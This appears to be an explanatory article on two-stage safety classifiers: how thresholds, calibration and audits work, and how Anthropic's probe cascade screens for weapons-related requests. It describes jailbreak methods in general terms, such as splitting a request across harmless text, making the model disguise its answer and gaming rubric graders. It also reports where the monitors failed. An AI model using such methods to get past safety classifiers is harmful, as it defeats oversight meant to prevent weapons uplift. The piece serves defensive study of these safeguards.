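# Cheap classifiers in front of costly safety review: how thresholds are set and how severity is judged

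## How a cheap first stage works and how its threshold is chosen

Companies that run AI models and social networks screen what people write, and what the models write back, for signs of serious harm, such as help with a weapon, a plan for violence or the abuse of a child. Large operators usually use a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier scores every case and only those that score high enough go on to a costlier review by a larger model or a person. They do this because reviewing everything closely would cost too much. But the cascade misses any harmful case that the classifier scores too low, because nobody looks at it again.

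Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), which is four million posts a month for each reviewer. A reviewer working around the clock and spending ten seconds on each post would get through about 260,000 a month. A language model reads faster than a person, but it also costs money to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Their cheaper option is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal states a language model has already computed while processing a prompt, so the only added computation is the probe's own small calculation.

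The *first stage* is the cheap classifier that scores every case and selects some for further review. The *second stage* is the costlier review of those cases by a larger model or a person. The *threshold* is the score at which a system passes a case on, blocks it or reports it. Some systems have two thresholds and review only the cases that score between them. The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases that the first stage sends to the second.

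The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a stage flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The same classifier has lower precision where harm is rarer.

*Severity* means how bad the harm would be if it happened, not how likely it is. *Presentation* means how a case looks on the surface, including its words, tone, topic and framing. A murder scene in a novel and a real threat can have much the same presentation but very different severity.

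### The face detector of 2001

People usually trace this design to a face detector. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) set out to find faces in photographs fast enough for live video. A detector of this kind slides a small window over the picture at many positions and sizes and classifies each window. Almost none of the windows contain a face. Their test set of 130 photographs had 507 faces in about 75 million windows, or roughly one in 148,000.

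Viola and Jones put very simple tests first. Their first classifier compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles (the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks), and it needs only two such comparisons and about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set. It then also passed 40% of the windows without faces, but later stages didn't have to examine the other 60%. The full detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but the average window needed only about ten features before a stage rejected it. The whole cascade took 0.067 seconds per picture, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single-stage classifier with 200 features.

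A false negative at an early stage is final, whereas a false positive only adds a little computation, so Viola and Jones treat the false negative rate as the key measure of an early filter. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, recommends cascades for problems where one class vastly outnumbers the other, with each stage trained for high detection and only modest false positive rates.

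Two of Viola and Jones's observations matter for safety review. First, later stages have a higher false positive rate than early ones at any given detection rate, because earlier stages have already removed the easy negatives. Second, loosening the last stage raises detection only up to a point. When Viola and Jones lowered the final threshold as far as it would go, detection rose only to the level of the cascade without its final stage. To find more faces, they had to loosen the second-to-last stage as well.

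The analogy is limited because safety teams don't know where all the harmful content is, whereas Viola and Jones knew the location of all 507 faces. People can also alter harmful content to get past a filter, while faces don't change in response to one.

### Cost, recall and a worked example

Let c1 be the cost of the first stage per case, c2 the cost of the second stage per case, and a the escalation rate. The average cost per case is then

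c1 + a·c2.

The escalation rate is a = b·r1 + (1 − b)·f1, where b is the base rate of harm, r1 is the first stage's recall and f1 is its false positive rate. When harm is rare, the first term is close to zero and a is close to f1. The cost of the second stage therefore depends almost entirely on how many harmless cases the first stage flags.

The recall of the whole cascade is

r1·r2,

where r2 is the second stage's recall on the harmful cases that the first stage flagged.

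Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. The first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The second stage has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate on the conversations it receives.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Never reviewed | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
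| Flagged by the second stage | about 86 | about 250 | about 336 |

If a review costs $5, the second stage costs $250,450, or about $2,900 for each harmful conversation found. Reviewing everything would cost $5 million. The share of harmful cases rises from 0.01% in the raw traffic to 0.19% among the escalated cases and about a quarter among the final flags. About three of every four people the system flags have therefore done nothing harmful, even though both stages' accuracy figures look good.

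A perfect second stage would catch at most 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, because the other five never reach it. In this example the second stage loses more harmful cases than the first, nine or ten against five, so an operator who wanted quick gains should start by improving the reviewer. But someone has read the cases that the second stage got wrong, and a better reviewer could go back to them, whereas the five that the first stage dropped leave no record.

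Here r2 means the second stage's recall on the cases that the first stage escalates, which can differ from its recall on harmful cases in general. Suppose an operator has measured the second stage on a general sample of harmful cases and found 90% recall. Multiplying by the first stage's recall of 0.95 gives 85.5%, but only if the two stages make their mistakes independently. If the second stage would have missed all five of the cases that the first stage drops in every 100, the cascade's recall stays at 90%. If it would have caught all five, recall falls to 85%. To find out where in that range a system lies, the operator has to measure the second stage on the escalated cases.

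Viola and Jones found that later stages face harder negatives, so a 0.5% false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic probably underestimates the rate on escalated traffic. If the rate on escalated traffic were 2%, the example would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and precision would fall below 8%.

When the base rate is tiny, small changes in the false positive rate have large effects on precision, the share of positive results that are correct. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. Precision is 100% if the test has no false positives, but falls to 4.9% with one false positive per 13,000 healthy people. Lowering recall from 100% to 90% as well only reduces precision from 4.9% to 4.5%.

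The results in the example depend on where the operator sets the first stage's threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and the escalation rate. Operators can choose the threshold by limiting the false positive rate, by filling their review capacity, or by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent.

### Fixing the false positive rate

In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the operator sets the highest tolerable false positive rate, α, and then looks for the classifier that misses the fewest harmful cases within that limit. If each case has a single score, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below α. The scores need not be probabilities, as long as a higher score means a higher chance of belonging to the flagged class (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics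 (NP-ROC)*).

The obvious way to set a threshold, lowering it until 5% of the harmless cases in a labelled sample score above it, often gives a true false positive rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, set a threshold on each to meet a 5% limit, and then computed the true false positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds met the limit. Cross-validation, the usual remedy for over-fitting, did no better.

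To keep the true false positive rate from exceeding a limit α, the operator deliberately aims for a lower rate. The operator sets aside n harmless cases not used in training, scores them and sorts the scores in ascending order. If the threshold is the k-th score, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n − j). The operator picks the smallest k that brings this chance below a chosen tolerance, say 5%. Even the strictest threshold, the highest score in the sample, leaves a chance of (1 − α)^n. At a 5% tolerance, a false positive limit of 5% therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases, and a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000. Most safety teams can collect that many, because ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless.

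The method can also limit missed cases. Tong and colleagues point out that in cancer diagnosis, the error to limit is the missed cancer. Viola and Jones similarly required their first filter to pass all the faces and accepted the resulting false positives. This version is much harder to apply to rare misuse because it requires a good supply of real harmful cases.

Limiting one type of error can allow the other to increase. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a data set on criminal reoffending, and shows that a classifier can reduce both types if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. A cascade can do the same by sending the undecided cases to its second stage.

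A fixed false positive rate is useful for comparing monitors because it does not change with the base rate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report recall at a false positive rate below 10% for this reason. Misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic, so a score that includes precision would look much better on the benchmark than in real use. However, a 10% false positive rate is high for real traffic. In the worked example, it would send almost 100,000 harmless conversations to review.

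### Filling the review capacity

Many operators set the threshold according to how many reviews they can pay for. If the team can handle 50,000 cases a day, they set it so that the 50,000 highest-scoring cases go to review. This method, too, only requires the classifier to rank cases correctly. Pramod and colleagues similarly describe the threshold as the setting that matches a monitor's sensitivity to how many false positives people can handle.

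In practice there are many queues, each with its own languages, content types and deadlines, and changing one threshold affects the load elsewhere. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator for content-moderation queues. In the simulation, content goes to human review depending on its type, its number of views since posting and whether a classifier's violation score falls under a threshold. An operator can change a threshold in the simulation and see the effect on the queues before changing it in the live system.

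A capacity threshold moves for reasons unrelated to harm. If traffic in the worked example doubled and the review team stayed the same size, the escalation rate would have to fall from 5% to 2.5%, and some conversations that deserved review would no longer get it. Keeping the threshold fixed also causes problems. Lykouris and Weng point out that both the flow of posts and the number of reviewers fluctuate, so a static threshold sometimes sends reviewers more posts than they can handle and at other times leaves them idle while the classifier makes mistakes they could have corrected.

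Lykouris and Weng's alternative takes the review queue into account. For each post, the algorithm estimates the loss from relying on the classifier alone over the time the post will stay visible. It also estimates the delay that one more review would cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting, and sends the post to a reviewer if the loss is larger. Almost any doubtful post therefore gets a review when the queue is short, but only those with large estimated losses do when it is long. Lykouris and Weng prove that relying on the classifier alone, or on people alone, produces an average shortfall that grows in proportion to the longest time a post stays up. Under their rule, the shortfall grows only with the square root of that time. The proof assumes that a human reviewer always sees the true harm of a post, which is optimistic.

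They also question the common practice of sending posts with borderline scores to human reviewers. Posts of a type that is nearly always slightly harmful may score close to the threshold, but a reviewer would learn little from them. Reviewers' time is better used on types that look harmless on average but include a few terrible cases, and an average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Comparing costs

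The remaining method puts the loss into the calculation directly. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful and L the loss that would be prevented by catching it. Escalating costs c2 for certain. With probability p the case is harmful, and the second stage then catches it with probability r2. So escalation pays when p·r2·L is greater than c2, that is, when

p > c2/(r2·L).

This follows a general rule from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Under this rule, it can be right to treat a case as harmful even when it is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a very large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with one rare class, compares the cost-based threshold with the usual default of one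 half. The default is correct only when both errors have the same cost, which is never the case in safety review.

With a $5 review and r2 = 0.9, the cut-off for a loss of $50,000 is 5/45,000, or about 0.011%. For a loss of $50, it is a thousand times higher, at 5/45, or about 11%. The lower cut-off is just above the 0.01% base rate in the worked example, so at a loss of $50,000, a conversation would nearly warrant review even if the first stage had provided no information about it.

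An error in judged severity moves the threshold by the same factor in the opposite direction. For example, a conversation with a 0.05% chance of leading to a $50,000 loss is well above the threshold and should go to review. If the system puts the loss at $5,000, perhaps because the user writes calmly and politely, the threshold rises tenfold to 0.11% and the conversation is not sent for review, even though the estimate of p was right. The other two methods, a fixed false positive rate and a fixed capacity, avoid this problem only because they ignore severity. They treat a case with a $50 loss and a case with a $50,000 loss the same if their scores are equal.

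Elkan allows the cost to differ from case to case, for example with the size of a card payment, and notes that it can be something other than money, such as the severity of an illness. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of zero to refusing a bad customer and one to refusing a good customer, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal. The equivalent mistake in safety review would be to count the review fee only when the case turns out to be harmless. The operator pays the $5 whether or not the case is harmless, and the formula above includes it either way.

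The formula omits the harm to both the person and the operator when the second stage wrongly flags someone harmless. If a wrongful flag did $1,000 of damage and the second stage wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless cases it received, each harmless escalation would cost $5 more on average, which would roughly double the cut-off.

When L is high, the rule may also call for more reviews than a team can do in a day. The natural correction is to let c2 rise with the length of the queue, so that it accounts for both the reviewer's wage and the reviews that one more case would displace. Lykouris and Weng in effect do this, which combines the cost rule with the capacity rule.

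### Why the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities

A classifier is *calibrated* if about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% probability turn out harmful, and likewise for other probabilities. The false-positive and capacity methods don't need calibration because they use only the order of the scores. The cost rule compares p with a ratio of two dollar amounts, so a tenfold error in p distorts the decision as much as a tenfold error in L.

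A classifier can rank cases well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Elkan noted in 2001 that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and popular type, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities far too close to zero or one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds the same fault in newer systems. It compares several guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best at classification but have less reliable confidence estimates.

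The most direct evidence comes from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested six fairly small, open-weight, general-purpose language models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six models were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. A temperature above one pulls every probability towards one half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A stated 99% becomes about 85% at a temperature of 2.7 and about 62% at 9.0. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the cases, so it does not help a classifier that ranks them badly.

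Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model misses little harm. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models but missed 54% of the harmful items. It may still be the right choice, depending on the costs. At Hu's average error rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the larger Qwen2.5-32B is better only if a miss costs at least about 1,900 times as much as a false alarm. If each review costs $5, Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice when a miss loses $50,000, but not when it loses $50.

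Even a well-calibrated probability is valid only for the kind of traffic it was calibrated on. Half of Hu's items are harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting a probability from one base rate to another. When half the original data are harmful, the formula multiplies the odds by b/(1 − b), where b is the new base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the calibrated 85% from above, which the raw model scored at 99%, becomes about 0.055%. A $5 review of that case is worthwhile if missing a harmful case would cost $50,000, but not if it would cost $5,000.

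Elkan's formula assumes that harmful cases have become rarer but that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. That is doubtful when users change how they write. The scores are also hard to check at the cut-offs that matter. To confirm that cases scored just below 0.011% are harmful less often than that, a team would have to review about 27,000 of them and find none harmful.

### What random audits can show

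The natural way to check a first stage is to closely read a random sample of the traffic it did not flag. This works well for common harms but turns up very little for rare ones.

In the worked example, 5 harmful conversations remain among the 949,910 that nobody reviewed. If a team reads 3,000 of these at random, the chance that the sample contains even one of the five is about 1.6%. A team that finds none can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After n clean cases, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the rule to Hanley and recommend it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had begun to report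 operations with no complications.

If an audit of 3,000 unreviewed conversations finds no harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.1%, or about 950 cases across all the unreviewed traffic. That result is consistent with the first stage missing either 5 harmful cases or 950, which would put its recall at 95% or 9% respectively.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the team would need to enlarge the sample to about 430,000 conversations, or 45% of everything the first stage let through. At $5 each, that would cost about $2.1 million, more than eight times the whole bill for the second stage. *Missing data as data* notes that a count of zero becomes good evidence of absence only as the sample approaches the full population. Reviewing a sample that large would cancel the cascade's savings. The auditors' recall also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse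 effects* advises readers who see "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If an auditor overlooks one harmful conversation in ten, the limit of 950 rises to about 1,050.

Reviewers label only the cases that reach them, so a classifier trained on their labels is never corrected on the kinds of cases it doesn't escalate. Lykouris and Weng reserve a little review capacity for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, taking these posts one at a time so they don't crowd out the rest. This directs review to cases where the classifier is uncertain, so it helps less with harmful cases that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

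Operators therefore have to measure first-stage recall on a test set of known harmful cases, and the result holds only to the extent that those cases resemble real ones. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs, trained on short prompts, generalised poorly to long ones. A team that measured 95% recall on short test prompts could have much lower recall on long conversations, and it would very likely still find no harmful cases if it audited 3,000 unflagged ones.

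## Anthropic's two-stage classifier for weapons-related requests

Anthropic uses classifiers to keep its Claude language models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers score a conversation while Claude is writing its answer, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. The main threat is *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives priority to *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because it expects that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

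Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions of the system:

- *separate classifiers*, one for questions and one for answers
- an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and the answer together
- a *two-model cascade*, which puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one
- a *probe cascade*, which uses an activation probe as the first stage

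### Reading the question and the answer together

The separate classifiers come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote most of the training conversations from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. Permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals. The question classifier scored the question before Claude began to answer. The answer classifier gave a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful.

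Each classifier had access to only half of the conversation. The question classifier could miss a request whose purpose became clear only once Claude started to respond. The answer classifier could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. For example, "yes, at six tomorrow" could confirm the time of a dinner or a robbery. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited both gaps. Some scattered the parts of a request through a longer, harmless text, and others made Claude disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only alongside the question.

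An exchange classifier scores the question first, then rescores the question and answer together as the answer grows. A harmful request split into scattered pieces often becomes visible when Claude starts to put them together, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the question that set up the disguise. This needed no special training, because Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing question classifier on the whole exchange. It used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to read the answers.

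These disguises also make Claude's answers worse. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

### How Anthropic set the thresholds

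Sharma and colleagues used a form of the Neyman-Pearson approach. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in their test set within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned to be hard to break, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

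For their own versions of the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat.

Anthropic fitted the two thresholds in its two-model cascade to different data. The second-stage threshold limits false positives. At that threshold, the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone, so the cascade can't refuse more than that.

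Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold for high recall, so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Viola and Jones set the threshold for their first face-detection filter in much the same way. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts, unlike OpenAI's biology filter, which screens by topic.

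That choice resulted in an escalation rate of about 10% of traffic. A service that refused 10% of its users' requests would be unworkable, but users usually don't notice when an exchange goes to the second stage.

The first stage accounts for most of the cascade's cost because it runs on every exchange, even though the smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one. For every dollar that the larger classifier would cost on all traffic, the cascade spends about 33 cents on its first stage and 10 cents on its second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the cost, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Overall, the two-model cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer and more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and the cascading accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

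### The probe

Eliminating escalations would have saved Anthropic only the remaining 23%, so further savings had to come from a first stage that needed less computation. The probe multiplies Claude's internal activations at each token by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

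A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Only a sustained run of high scores then counts as harmful. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which is updated with each new score and requires storing only one number.

The training labels also caused difficulty because each one applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss function, which penalises wrong predictions equally at every token, would push the probe towards a 50% score on that paragraph.

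Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The score is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of harm, so zero means an even chance. A passage with a score of +4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a passage with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then give the innocent opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm takes nearly all the weight. That suits live use, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. On recorded jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

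When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

The probe selects the exchanges for the second stage, and its score then counts for slightly more than half of the decision. Suppose the system refused whenever z_final was above zero. If the probe put the chance of harm at 12% (a logit of −2), the system would refuse only if the classifier put it above 92%. If the probe put it at 88%, a classifier estimate above 8% would be enough.

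Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier helps because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the average using the same exchanges they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

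Because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, the probe misses some attacks that the classifier would catch, and in a cascade the classifier never scores them. On the recorded attacks, the gain from averaging outweighed this loss, and the cascade let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier did when it scored everything. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so scientists probably account for a disproportionate share of the escalations.

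### Cost and refusals

The probe cascade is the production version. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a *shadow deployment*, meaning that it scored live traffic without acting on it.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Escalation rate | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | no second stage | 0.073% |
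| Exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The cost formula from the previous section accounts for the last step. If the probe uses almost no computing, the probe cascade uses 5.5% of the computing that the second-stage classifier would need for all traffic. The two-model cascade uses about 43%, just under eight times as much, which matches the table. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

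Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500 (0.05%), or one in every 110 escalated. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all queries and don't say how many of the refused ones were harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most 100 of the 500 refusals could be correct.

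The older design has two published refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons, found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points over an unguarded model in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the design with newer training data covering all four kinds of weapon and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It refused 0.073% of queries in its first week on production traffic. A conversation can contain many queries, and that alone makes a rate per conversation higher than a rate per query.

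The size of the drop in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured from 0.073% the drop is about 32%. The probe cascade refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the two-model cascade did.

### What the red-teaming counts can support

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack each version through a bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The attackers get eight forbidden questions and try to find one method that makes Claude answer all of them. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight. They divide the count by the number of queries, because attackers tested some versions far more than others.

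These counts are small, so each is compatible with a range of true rates. If vulnerabilities are found independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives that range. The intervals below are calculated this way from the counts and rates that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
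| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-model cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The four versions together had 21 vulnerabilities in about 1.69 million queries, or 12.4 per million. That rate lies inside all the intervals, so the counts can't be used to rank the versions. The first and last versions look furthest apart, with 14 vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of falling in the probe cascade's share of the queries, and the probe cascade would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The corresponding figure for the exchange classifier against the separate classifiers is 25%, so there is little evidence for Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier cut successful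 attempts by more than half.

The counts give more support to a broader claim, that reading the question and answer together probably helps. The three later versions all do this, and they had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 4.5%, or roughly double that in a two-sided test. It is unclear whether the probe cascade is more robust than the two-model cascade, and the case for it rests mainly on its needing less compute.

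Even these intervals are too narrow, because one attacker may send thousands of related queries. Anthropic also changed the test conditions starting with the two-model cascade, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and no longer charging queries against a credit allowance. The sample questions should have made attackers more efficient, but free queries may have led them to send more per discovery, which would lower the measured rate even if the classifier were no better.

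Cunningham and colleagues also report that the only vulnerability found in the probe cascade took 30 hours to discover, the longest minimum discovery time of any version. But if testers find thirteen vulnerabilities in one system and one in another, the fastest of the thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than the single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The bounty results for universal jailbreaks look better. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The attackers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result, after 100 hours, and no attack on the probe cascade did in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

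For the two-model cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no single attack in the programme got all eight answers at close to full detail. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Measuring severity by the detail of the answer

Anthropic judges whether an attack succeeded by measuring how much of a dangerous answer the attacker obtained. Sharma and colleagues first put each forbidden question to a model that was not trained to refuse. A language model then compiled the key information from those answers into a list, called a *rubric*. A grading model gives the attacker's answer a point for each item on the list that it contains, and the attack succeeds on that question if the score is at least half the average score of the model not trained to refuse.

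This method depends much less on presentation than a judgement of tone or topic would. Polite wording doesn't raise the score, and the grader can score an answer in another language. Counting how many questions an attack gets answered also suits a long project. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is about 0.6%. The model assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others, and a universal jailbreak would break that assumption.

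The rubric can still give high scores to answers that are long but not very dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. Long, rambling answers earned points by covering many topics, and questions reworded to sound innocent drew general technical answers that matched some of the rubric's items. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, and they say the rubric did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from instructions that someone could act on. Giving every item equal points also distorts the scores, because leaving out one step might ruin a procedure while leaving out another changes little.

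The pass mark is also a choice. The bounty programme uses 50%, with a bonus for answers above 75%. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, an answer had to cover only 25% of the topics, include at least two distinct harmful ones, and pass a check that it addressed the original question. Their best-known result, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, uses that lower mark, so it can't be compared directly with the bounty results.

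Anthropic has since proposed a broader measure of jailbreak severity for cyber-attacks, noting that no agreed framework exists for describing it. According to Quartz (2026), the measure would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how widely it works, how easily someone could turn the results into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. The bounty programme's measures correspond roughly to the first two criteria.

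### Known attacks and unknown ones

Of the two thresholds in the two-model cascade, the false positive limit carries over better to live traffic because ordinary users aren't trying to change their scores. Systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The first-stage threshold ensures high recall on the attacks in Anthropic's red-team collection, but attackers look for methods that score low, so even 99% recall on the collection would not guarantee high recall on new attacks.

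Both teams tried to test for this. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from their training data, and the guarded system refused more than 95% of them. Cunningham and colleagues ran a test on unfamiliar red-teamers for the same purpose. Such tests are much better than holding back a random sample of familiar attacks, but the held-out attacks still came from people Anthropic had employed or invited, working on its list of questions.

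The record so far suggests caution. Sharma and colleagues' prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but further testing of the design found both of the weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier. The first stage of the two-model cascade flagged nearly every known attack, and the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak at full detail in 569,000 queries. However, a footnote reports that outside experts with more skill and better tools found several, which is stronger evidence for caution.

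For the probe cascade, the rule of three from the previous section gives an upper limit of about 15 universal jailbreaks per million queries. This limit applies only to attackers like those in the programme. A rate per query also understates the danger, because an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak can use it on every question and share it with others.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it would also run more powerful classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks that people were using. These can take longer and cost more per exchange than a classifier that runs while Claude is answering, so they might catch attacks that the live system scores too low. By February 2026 Anthropic had given this work less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". It relies more on the bounty programme, which has averaged over 100 active participants a month, and on contractors who search the dark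 web for jailbreaks. Both are likely to miss a jailbreak that its inventor keeps secret.

### Changes later in 2026

The 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate are for one system on one model in December 2025. According to its February risk report, Anthropic has repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper, and it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. The report also lists customers who can use Claude without the classifiers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions.

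Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says the company has kept real-time classifiers, the bounty programme and vetted exemptions for biological and chemical risks. It also mentions classifiers that block chemical-weapons content with no legitimate use. Anthropic seems to have extended the two-stage design to cybersecurity. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes Opus 5's protection against cyber-attacks as a probe that screens all traffic and escalates to a trained language model.

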